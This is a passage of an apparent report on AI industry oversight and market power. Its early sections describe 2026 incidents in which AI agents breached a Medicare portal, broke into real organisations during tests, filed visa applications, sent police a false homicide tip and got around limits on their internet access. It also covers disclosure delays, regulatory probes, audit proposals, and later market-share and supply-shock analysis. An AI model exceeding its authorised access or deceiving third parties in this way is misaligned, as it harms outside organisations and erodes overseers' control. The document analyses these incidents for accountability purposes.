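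Reviewers who see such records can notice when two of them conflict. They are much less likely to notice a missing record unless they can choose what to examine, so a review should state who selected its evidence. Reviewers may also need to be checked themselves. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the US Federal Trade Commission's investigation covers METR as well as the two developers.

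### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to report its breach of an Australian government site. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. On 19 June, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach (84 counting from 18 June, the US date).

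The agency did not notice OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach only nine days after the email. Disclosure took at least 29 days if the count stops when OpenAI sent the email, and at least 38 if it stops when those officials knew. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but emailing an inbox that staff check once a day is a weak form of disclosure.

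On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing training incidents after the revelations about Hugging Face.

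Hugging Face noticed an intruder and announced it. OpenAI then searched its old records and found other breaches. Of the four cases, this one gives the best evidence that an outsider changed what a developer did. OpenAI might have searched without the announcement, though, for example if its own staff had noticed the agents' behaviour a week later.

Kwon also told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information. It had previously waited to learn more of the facts. The company's next incidents will show whether this promise changed anything. Disclosing an incident in two days instead of 29 would be a clear improvement, but it would not show whether the inquiry, the press or OpenAI's own embarrassment caused the change.

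Outsiders can now check much of the timeline. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its own system on 15 September, and in November a minister released the emails at a senator's request. OpenAI's statement that it found no evidence of access to patient-level records is harder to check, because doing so requires OpenAI's logs unless the agency's systems also recorded what the agent opened.

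### Anthropic's disclosures

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) reports that a configuration mistake had left the test environments connected to the internet when they should have been isolated. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

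Anthropic's announcement came only days after OpenAI's, so OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted it. Knowing when Anthropic began looking for such incidents would help settle this. If it began before July, its own monitoring explains more of the disclosure.

Anthropic disclosed more cases in October. One of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), a department official said none were processed. Another model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The police published that case themselves on the day of Anthropic's report, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary). Anthropic found these incidents in late September and later restricted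 some of its models' internet access during testing.

Organisations not involved in an incident can sometimes detect it too. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, an independent AI laboratory, found a failed attempt by AI agents to attack the US Department of Education's website. The agents were presumably OpenAI's. An outsider can see what reaches a website, but usually needs the developer's records to be sure which company's model sent it.

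### Pauses and a dropped pledge

Both companies also stopped some work without an order from a regulator. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a wider pause, covering other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal).

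News reports give different causes for the September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. The Associated Press linked it to incidents in the summer, when agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI was reacting mainly to something it had seen internally if the Press Trust of India is right, but outside pressure may have played a larger part if the Associated Press is right.

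Anthropic had moved the other way in February 2026, when it removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The pledge was voluntary, so no regulator could enforce it. Yet in August Anthropic announced that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Whether a company has pledged to pause is therefore a poor guide to whether it will.

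*Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that in late November the leaders of both companies cited their own pauses while calling for stricter rules. One way to tell whether a firm chose to pause or an effective outside check made it do so is to ask who can end the pause. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so the decision was OpenAI's. A company under a regulator's order would need the regulator's agreement to resume.

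The order of events can also rule out some explanations. OpenAI announced its August pause before the European Commission sent its first formal requests for information, so those requests cannot have caused the pause. But OpenAI may have paused because it expected an investigation, since the Commission's enforcement powers had taken effect on 2 August.

Dated internal records would be more convincing. If managers had approved a release on Monday and cancelled it on Wednesday, after a regulator objected on Tuesday, the objection probably mattered, but it did not if they had already cancelled on Monday. The records would also show how costly the restraint was. Shelving GPT-6.1 may have delayed OpenAI's sales by only a few weeks, because the company was selling the later GPT-6.2 Astra by late November.

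With more incidents, researchers could compare developers covered by a new law with similar developers that are not. Suppose the average disclosure time falls from 30 days to 10 in the first group and from 30 to 20 in the second. The law's effect is then about 10 days, because the other 10 days of the first group's reduction would probably have happened anyway. The comparison works badly if developers use the same procedures everywhere. A European rule might then shorten disclosure times worldwide, and the comparison would show no effect.

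### Enforcement up to December 2026

Regulators had asked many questions about these incidents by early December, but public reports mention no fine or court ruling. In Europe, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside testing and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

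The requests about training data could provide unusually good evidence of an effect, because the companies that received them had taken no part in the AI Office's informal talks about compliance. If most of these companies publish a summary within a few months, the requests will be the most likely reason, and anyone can check the dates.

The questions about the incidents became more specific over time. The AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient (Euronews, relayed in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). It also asked how they had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).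 The answers would help to show whether any decisions had changed.

In early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The legal basis is also uncertain. The AI Act exempts some research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment.

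In the United States, the FTC confirmed to CBS News that it had sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general had meanwhile sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

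The White House required AI companies in October to report and remedy security incidents. Aydogan notes that its statement specified no penalty for companies that fail to comply. The Australian government was considering its own reporting requirement, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

### Why counts of sanctions and incidents mislead

A low number of sanctions can mean that developers obey the law or that nobody enforces it. The number depends on three things:

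sanctions = violations × share detected × share of detected violations punished

With invented numbers, two very different countries can impose the same number of sanctions.

| | Violations | Detected | Punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developers, strong regulator | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Careless developers, weak regulator | 40 | 4 | 2 |

Before the EU's enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect, researchers and civil-society groups argued that the law's credibility depended on regulators' willingness to use penalties, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected orders to correct problems to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. A count of fines alone would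 leave out both kinds of order.

The number of disclosed incidents is just as ambiguous. Suppose 200 incidents happen one month and developers find 10 per cent of them, so they report 20. The next month, only 100 happen, but better monitoring catches 60 per cent, so they report 60. The number of reports has tripled even though there are half as many incidents.

Something similar may have happened in 2026. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of cybersecurity incidents involving its agents, but it has also searched much harder than before. Its review of past tests goes back to November 2025, and it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models examine about 50 petabytes of data. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving the country's government websites. That would be reassuring if Anthropic had searched as thoroughly as OpenAI, but we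 can't tell how hard a company looked from the number of incidents it knows about.

Incident counts should also be compared with the number of agent runs that could have caused an incident. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, so 100 affected organisations might represent a tiny rate per run. But most of those runs may never have had a chance to reach an outside website, in which case the relevant denominator is much smaller. The number of incidents is also uncertain. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that companies sometimes seem unaware of what their own agents are doing and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

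### Random audits and incident logs

Random audits would help because the auditors, not the developer, choose which runs to examine. If a fraction *f* of all runs involves an incident and the auditors examine *n* of them, the chance that their sample includes at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one run in 10,000 involves an incident, examining 30,000 runs gives a 95 per cent chance of including one. A developer with a billion runs would have about 100,000 such incidents, so finding none in the sample would be good evidence that its incident rate was lower. But if there were only ten incidents in the billion runs, auditors would need to examine about 300 million runs for the same chance of including one. They could improve their odds by drawing more of the sample from riskier runs, such as those with internet access.

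Random audits can also measure how often developers violate rules unrelated to break-ins. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, points out that the law's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. It calls on the EU to verify claims about compute use and test results. Auditors who checked a random sample of these claims could estimate how many were false, including at companies that nobody had complained about.

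A mandatory incident log would supply the dates needed to calculate detection and disclosure times. It should record when each incident happened, who found it and when, when each affected party learned of it, and what the developer changed. It should also record how many runs the developer searched and how. Australians learned the detailed dates of the Medicare case only after a senator asked for the documents. With a log, a regulator could have seen OpenAI's August entry while the company was still deciding whom to tell.

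Developers can log only the incidents they detect, and some may leave out incidents they want to hide. Auditors could estimate how many are missing by checking the log against their own random sample. If they found 20 incidents and only 12 were in the log, they would estimate that the log contained about 60 per cent of all incidents. If the log had 600 entries, they would estimate about 1,000 incidents in total.

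The estimate would be too low if the auditors used the developer's own detection software, because both would miss the same incidents. They should also collect evidence from possible victims. Hugging Face found the break-in on its own systems, without relying on OpenAI's monitoring.

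## Volatility: how much shares and ranks move in ordinary times

If two firms hold 70 and 30 per cent of a market, the HHI is 5,800. If they swap places over the next year, the HHI is still 5,800, even though the market has a new leader. Measures of volatility record such changes. Volatility matters for power because a firm that may soon lose its lead has less time to exploit it, and customers who expect better rivals have less reason to accept its terms.

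### Measures of movement

In 1962 the economists Stephen Hymer and Peter Pashigian proposed an instability index, which adds up the absolute changes in firms' shares:

instability index = Σ|sᵢ,ₜ − sᵢ,ₜ₋₁|

With shares written as fractions, the index is 0 if no share changes and 2 if entirely new firms take over the market. Total gains equal total losses, so half the index is the net fraction of the market that has moved between firms. When the two firms above swap places, the index is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

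One measure of rank turnover is the number of firms whose rank changes. The entry rate is the number of new firms divided by the number of firms at the start. The table applies these measures to four firms that begin with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent.

| Later shares of the same four firms (per cent) | Change in HHI | Instability index | Firms that change rank | Entry rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
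| 30, 40, 20, 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 2 | 0 |
| 50, 25, 15, 10 | +450 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40, 30, 20, 0 (ten newcomers take 1 each) | −90 | 0.20 | 1, which leaves | 250% |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0 | 0.80 | 4 | 0 |

In the first three rows a tenth of the market moves between firms, so the instability index is the same. But in the first row the leader loses first place, in the second it pulls further ahead, and in the third only the smallest firm is affected. Ranks, by contrast, don't show how much share has moved. Two firms with 51 and 49 per cent can change places after a tiny movement, while a firm that falls from 90 to 60 per cent stays first.

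A high entry rate doesn't necessarily change the leaders' positions either. In the personal computer industry, entry peaked in the 1980s, yet market shares were relatively stable. Asplund and Nocke note that industries with high entry rates also tend to have high exit rates, so newcomers may mostly be replacing one another. The OECD's count of language-model developers, which rose from 9 to 47, does not show how many others entered and left.

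The HHI and the movement of shares are mathematically related. Papadogonas and Droucopoulos give a formula, derived by the economist Cable in 1997, for the sum of squared changes:

Σ(sᵢ,ₜ − sᵢ,₀)² = ΔH + 2(H₀ − nρσ₀σₜ − 1/n)

Here H₀ is the starting HHI on the scale from 0 to 1, ΔH is its change, n is the number of firms, σ₀ and σₜ are the standard deviations of the shares at the two dates, and ρ is the correlation between earlier and later shares. If two firms with shares of 70 and 30 per cent swap places, ΔH is 0, ρ is −1 and the formula gives 0.32. If nothing changes, ρ is 1 and it gives 0. Because the formula includes the starting HHI, a statistical link across industries between concentration and share movement may partly result from the arithmetic.

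The result also depends on the interval measured. If a firm gains 10 percentage points of share from its only rival in spring and loses them again in autumn, the index is 0.2 for each half-year but 0 for the whole year.

### OpenAI overtaken by Anthropic

Reported revenue gives a rough example of these measures in AI, if we treat OpenAI and Anthropic as the whole market. Annualised revenue projects a company's recent sales over a full year. At the end of 2025, it was about $20 billion for OpenAI and $9 billion for Anthropic. By mid-2026, it was reportedly about $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic.

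More recently, Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $81 billion on October 31, 2026, according to a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

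| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Shares | HHI | Instability index since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $20bn | $9bn | 69%, 31% | about 5,720 | – |
| Mid-2026 | $40bn | $65bn | 38%, 62% | about 5,280 | 0.62 |
| October and November 2026 | $50bn | $81bn | 38%, 62% | about 5,280 | less than 0.01 |

In the first half of 2026 the HHI fell by less than 8 per cent, a mild decline in concentration. The instability index of 0.62 means that a share equal to almost a third of the two companies' combined revenue had moved from one to the other, and the leader had changed. After that, both companies grew by about a quarter and their shares hardly moved.

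These figures are unaudited, come partly from unnamed sources and refer to slightly different dates. The companies also define them differently. OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reports that Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

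Even reports about the same company at almost the same date can disagree widely. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. The company's chief financial officer later said it had ended that month with close to $50 billion in annualised revenue. If we used $70 billion in the last row of the table, OpenAI's share would be 46 per cent and the instability index would be 0.17 instead of almost 0, so nearly all the movement since the summer would come from the choice of source.

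Quarterly revenue is a useful check because it counts past sales instead of projecting future ones. OpenAI had $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, according to Jin and Driebusch, in *OpenAI’s second-quarter sales show tepid growth compared with Anthropic*. It had $10 billion in the third, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's amended filing, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), implies about $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion for the same quarters.

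OpenAI's share of the combined total was therefore 55 per cent, then 37, then 37 again. The instability index was 0.36 between the first and second quarters and less than 0.01 between the second and third. Both the quarterly and annualised figures show that Anthropic moved ahead in the first half of the year and that shares then settled.

The accounting difference is unlikely to explain the change of leader. With OpenAI's figure unchanged, cloud partners would have to keep about 41 per cent of Anthropic's reported third-quarter revenue for the two companies to be level. Treating the two companies as the whole market has a larger effect on the index. If other developers held a constant third of the market, the index would fall from 0.62 to 0.41.

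### Growth without switching

Shares can change without any customer switching supplier. OpenAI's annualised revenue doubled in the first half of 2026 while its share fell from 69 to 38 per cent, a fall that could have happened without any customer leaving.

Much of Anthropic's growth appears to have come from existing customers. According to Financial Express, the company reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent in its filing. This measure compares a group of customers' current spending with the same group's earlier spending, usually a year before, so these customers were spending about nine times as much. Some may have moved work from OpenAI, but others may just have used more AI.

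The difference matters for power in Dahl's sense. A customer who has switched suppliers has shown that leaving is possible, while one who has only spent more may have become harder for the supplier to replace, or more dependent on it. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need records of how individual customers divide their spending between developers, and how that changes after a price rise or a new release.

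Some movement is also due to chance. Suppose two firms compete for 100 customers of equal size, and each customer chooses between them at random every year. The expected instability index is about 0.11, although neither firm has done anything to win business. With 10,000 customers it is about 0.01. A market with a few very large buyers can therefore look more competitive than one with many small buyers, only because each buyer's decision moves the shares further.

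### A new leading model every seven weeks

The lead changes far more often in capability than in revenue. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an Epoch AI analysis of which model had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for about a year until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By about June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, and the median lead had lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months.

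The 17 changes in the lead are between models, so they include any in which a company's new model overtook its own previous one. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's scores, counts 12 changes between companies. The two counts aren't fully comparable, because Globaia's scores differ somewhat from Epoch AI's and its series ends later. If they were, at least 5 of the 17 changes would be a company overtaking itself.

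The lead has passed mostly among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 was developed in the United States. Each company's share of days in first place would be a useful addition to the number of lead changes. If three companies each led for a third of the time, the effective number of leaders would be 3, whether they changed places every week or once a year.

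Because Epoch AI's scores are uncertain, some changes of leader may not reflect real improvements. A stricter count would include only changes in which the new leader was clearly better.

Revenue does not follow every change in the ranking. Anthropic's quarterly sales passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, after the leading model had changed frequently for more than two years. Customers may see no need to switch when the best models are close, which implies that the leader has little power over them. Switching may also cost too much for a lead that lasts seven weeks, in which case their current supplier may have a lot of power over them.

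### Great powers and war

Political scientists have studied whether concentration and movement affect how actors behave. In *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (1972), J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey measured each major power's share of the group's population, industrial capacity and military strength every five years from 1820 to 1965. They compared the distribution of these shares with the amount of war that followed.

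Their measure of concentration, CON, is a rescaled HHI:

CON = √[(Σsᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

It is 0 when all n states have equal shares and 1 when one state has everything. They also used the change in CON from one period to the next, and a measure of movement:

movement = Σ|sᵢ,ₜ − sᵢ,ₜ₋₁| / [2(1 − s_min)]

The numerator is the instability index. The denominator is the largest value the numerator could have, which it would reach if the state with the smallest starting share, s_min, took everything. For the two AI companies between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, CON falls from 0.38 to 0.24 and movement is 0.45.

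The study compared two theories of how uncertainty affects war. In the first, roughly equal powers whose shares keep shifting are cautious because they cannot be sure who would win. In the second, a clear and stable hierarchy prevents war because weaker states know they would lose, so they give way. The first theory fitted the nineteenth-century data better, with less war when capabilities were more evenly spread, but the second fitted the twentieth-century data better, with less war when capabilities were more concentrated.

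Dividing the period at 1900 leaves fewer than 20 observations in each part, so a few large wars can strongly affect the results. The measures also treat each state as a separate actor. Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War*, separated the distribution of power from the pattern of alliances and argued that power concentrated in two states limits the size of wars, but alliances clustered into two blocs make war more likely. Almost four decades after the original study, Lee Ray and Bentley (2010), in *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict*, were still examining whether concentration and conflict were connected at all.

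The reversal between centuries is a reason not to assume that more movement always makes powerful actors behave better. Wayman's objection also applies to AI, since developers linked by investments and supply contracts may not act fully independently, even though their shares are counted separately.

### Competition, rotation and fragility

High volatility can be a sign of open competition, of a few insiders taking turns, or of firms that could easily fail. Low volatility can mean that firms have agreed not to compete or that customers are content. Other measurements can help separate these explanations.

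| Possible explanation | What else to measure | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Newcomers' share, and customers who switch | Newcomers win substantial business and customers leave quickly |
| Rotation within a closed group | Different leaders over several years, and their suppliers | The same few names, dependent on the same inputs |
| Fragility | Reserves and losses compared with fixed commitments | A modest fall in sales would threaten a firm's survival |

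Some evidence from 2026 supports each. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September and stalled after a weaker response to GPT-6.2, which suggests that customers respond to quality. Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable* reports that better open-weight models are leading some developers to switch from OpenAI and Anthropic to save money. These are signs of competition, although neither article measures how many customers moved.

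The capability ranking looks more like rotation, because the lead changes often but rarely passes to a new company. *Market Share and Leadership Instability in Antitrust Analysis* (Lima and Resende, 2020) describes statistical tests of whether relative market shares tend to return to a stable level and whether specific rivals converge. These tests could distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one, but they need a much longer series than three quarters of revenue data.

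Companies' market shares and ranks can also change while control inside each company stays the same. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company organised by the co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust can elect and remove directors who will make up a majority of the board. Investors can trade ordinary shares, and Anthropic can gain or lose the lead in revenue, without changing either arrangement.

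The companies' commitments make them fragile. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, and its November revenue was nearly 20 per cent below its internal outlook for the quarter. It reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to cover about three years of operating losses at the third quarter's rate of $10.9 billion. Anthropic's operating losses are much smaller, but the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of its purchase and lease commitments by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. That averages about $108 billion a year, a third more than its annualised revenue in October, so Anthropic needs to keep growing even if it keeps its current market share.

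## Shocks: what breaks, who recovers and who gains

A shock is a sudden event that adds or removes supply, access or demand, such as an earthquake, an export ban or the release of a cheap rival product. Shocks can change who holds power. They can also reveal dependence that nobody noticed in normal times. For example, a company that copes well with ordinary changes in sales may still fail if it suddenly loses its main supplier.

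We can measure a shock's effects by how far service falls, how long it takes to return to normal, and where market shares settle afterwards. Shares may stay changed long after service recovers.

### Depth, duration and lost service

Let Q(t) be the level of service at time t, as a percentage of normal. If the shock begins at t₀ and service is back to normal at t₁, then

depth = 100 − lowest value of Q(t)

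time to recovery = t₁ − t₀

lost service = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁

On a graph, the integral is the area between the line for normal service and the curve for actual service. Its unit is the per cent-day, and 100 per cent-days equal one day with no service.

| Invented outage at a cloud firm | Depth | Time to recovery | Lost service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service falls to 20% for 2 days, then returns to normal | 80 | 2 days | 160 per cent-days |
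| Service falls to 40% and recovers steadily over 10 days | 60 | 10 days | 300 per cent-days |
| Service falls to 90% for 40 days, then returns to normal | 10 | 40 days | 400 per cent-days |

The deepest outage causes the smallest total loss, but it could still be the worst for a hospital that needs the service every hour. A developer training a model might hardly mind a two-day pause. A regulator should therefore publish each outage's depth and duration as well as its total loss.

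In a fast-growing industry, whether a developer has returned to "normal" after a shock depends on whether normal means its earlier capacity or its earlier share. Suppose a developer with 20 per cent of all compute loses it in a fire and, six months later, has rebuilt exactly what it had. If everyone else's compute triples each year, theirs has grown by a factor of 1.73, and the developer's share is 12.6 per cent. It has regained all its earlier compute, but its position relative to its rivals is much weaker.

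### Stable service and stable shares

A dominant firm can keep service running during a shock and end up with a larger share of the market. Suppose four cloud firms have market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, so the HHI is 3,000. The firm with 20 per cent loses its only data centre, and a fifth of all service stops until the firm rebuilds or its customers switch to another supplier.

| What happens next | Disruption | Lost service | Shares afterwards (per cent) | HHI |
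|---|---|---|---|---|
| The largest firm takes all the customers | 7 days | 140 per cent-days | 60, 30, 10 | 4,600 |
| Two newcomers take half of the customers each | 30 days | 600 per cent-days | 40, 30, 10, 10, 10 | 2,800 |
| The firm rebuilds and its customers return | 90 days | 1,800 per cent-days | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 |

The fastest recovery produces the most concentrated market. A regulator that looked only at lost service would prefer the first outcome, and might even encourage customers to use the largest firm because it has the most spare capacity. If it looked only at concentration, it would prefer the second, even though customers wait four times as long.

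The gain may also be temporary. One way to measure how much of it lasts is

persistence = (share a year later − share before) / (share at its peak − share before)

Persistence is the fraction of its gain in share that the largest firm still holds a year later. If its share rises from 40 to 60 per cent and has fallen back to 50 a year later, persistence is 0.5. The one-year interval is arbitrary, and would be too short if most customers had signed three-year contracts during the emergency.

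The residual supply index can help identify in advance which suppliers the market could not do without, but it does not show who would gain a lost supplier's customers.

### How shocks travel through suppliers

Economists long assumed that shocks to individual firms or sectors hardly affect the whole economy, because good and bad shocks cancel out. If an economy has *n* equal sectors with independent shocks, the size of its overall fluctuations is proportional to 1/√n, so an economy with a hundred times as many sectors would fluctuate a tenth as much.

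Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012), in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that this argument can fail when sectors buy from one another. In their simplest case, one sector is the only supplier to all the others. A shock to that sector reaches every other sector, and adding more sectors does not make the economy safer.

The number of connections matters less than how unequal they are. Shocks average out even in the densest possible network, where every sector buys equally from all the others, but not when a few sectors supply a disproportionate number of others. Indirect connections matter too, since a sector with only two customers can affect the whole economy if those two supply everyone else. TSMC and ASML are in roughly this position in AI.

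Acemoglu and colleagues applied their theory to 1997 data on 474 American industries. They found that a few sectors played such a role, and estimated that fluctuations shrink more slowly than 1/n^0.15 as the number of sectors, n, grows. At that rate, a hundred times as many sectors would only halve the fluctuations. The estimate assumes that the pattern among the 474 industries would continue if the economy were divided much more finely.

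The model also weights each input by its share of spending, so it can understate the damage from losing a cheap but essential input. In the model, halving the supply of an input with a weight of 0.0001 reduces output by about 0.007 per cent. But if every chip needs a fixed amount of gallium, halving the gallium supply halves the number of chips. The damage from losing a supplier therefore depends on how easily its customers can replace what it sells, which researchers have to measure.

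### Evidence from natural disasters

Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, measured how shocks spread from suppliers to their customers, using natural disasters in the United States between 1978 and 2013. Listed companies there have to name any customer that accounts for more than 10 per cent of their sales, so they could link suppliers to customers. They counted a supplier as hit when a major disaster struck the county where it had its headquarters. They compared sales growth at its customers with sales growth at companies whose suppliers had not been hit.

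Customers' sales grew by about 10 per cent on average, but growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points when a disaster hit one of their suppliers. This is a large drop given that the suppliers accounted for only about 2.5 per cent of their customers' costs. The disasters reduced the suppliers' own sales growth by roughly 3 to 5 points, so damage proportional to their share of costs would have lowered customers' growth by only about a tenth of a point.

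The customers suffered much more when the supplier was hard to replace. Barrot and Sauvagnat judged this by whether the supplier's industry sells specialised or standard goods, how much the supplier spends on research, and how many patents it has.

| Sign that a supplier is hard to replace | Fall in customers' sales growth: hard to replace | Fall in customers' sales growth: easier to replace |
|---|---|---|
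| Specialised goods | 4.3 points | 0.2 points |
| High research spending | 3.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Many patents | 3.4 points | 1.6 points |

None of the effects in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. The disasters did no more damage to specialised suppliers than to other suppliers, so the difference comes from what happened to their customers.

Suppliers' sales growth fell in the quarter after the disaster, but their customers' sales growth was lowest about a year after it. An indicator based on customers' sales growth three months after the disaster would have missed most of the damage.

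A company can also return to normal growth without fully recovering. If its sales fall from 100 to 97 and then go back to 100, its growth is first negative and then unusually high. Barrot and Sauvagnat found no such rebound on average, so the suppliers' customers did not make up their lost sales later. For each dollar of sales a supplier lost, its customers lost $2.40.

The damage also reached the customers' other suppliers, which the disaster had not touched. A car maker that cannot get one part buys fewer of all the others. In AI, a halt in chip packaging could similarly leave memory makers with fewer orders. This is one reason competitors may want each other to survive. In 2008 the head of Ford asked the US Senate to support General Motors and Chrysler, because 80 per cent of Ford's supplier network overlapped with theirs and their collapse could have caused Ford's suppliers to fail too.

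These results have limits as a guide to AI. The sample leaves out private companies and small supply relationships, although the economists got similar results with a different network that included private firms. On average, 40 per cent of a supplier's employees worked outside the county of its headquarters, so some suppliers counted as hit may have lost little production, which would make the estimates too low. Disasters also end, as customers expect, whereas an export ban may last for years. Customers facing a ban therefore have more to lose and more reason to look for a substitute.

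### The 2011 earthquake in Japan

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced a shock further along the supply chain, using records of suppliers and customers for about half of all Japanese firms. The shock was the magnitude 9.0 earthquake that struck Japan's north-east coast in March 2011, followed by a tsunami and the failure of the Fukushima nuclear plant. They compared firms at different numbers of supply links from the disaster area with firms more links away.

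| Relationship to a firm in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth in the following year |
|---|---|
| Customer | 3.8 points |
| Customer of a customer | 2.8 points |
| Supplier | 3.1 points |
| Supplier of a supplier | 2.1 points |

The effect weakened with distance but was still substantial two steps away. It also reached both suppliers and customers, because firms in the disaster area stopped buying as well as selling. Losing a large AI developer could therefore hurt the cloud firms and chipmakers it depends on as well as its users.

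The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6 per cent of Japan's output, and their growth fell by 2.2 percentage points, which by itself would have reduced national growth by about 0.1 points. Carvalho and colleagues estimated the total effect at 0.47 points. When they removed the links between firms inside and outside the disaster area from their model, the effect was 0.21 points, so the links more than doubled the damage.

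The two studies differ on how easily firms can replace inputs. Barrot and Sauvagnat's results fit a model in which a firm can hardly replace one supplier's input with another's. Carvalho and colleagues estimated that Japanese firms could do so to some extent, but could not easily make up for missing inputs with more labour and machinery. The Japanese data include many more ordinary firms and products, which may explain part of the difference. Advanced packaging and EUV machines seem closer to the hard-to-replace inputs in the American study, but neither study covers them.

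### China's gallium controls

China produces almost all of the world's gallium and has used this position to restrict supply. According to Akimitsu, it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023. In 2024 it cut American buyers off from both, and gallium became much more expensive outside China.

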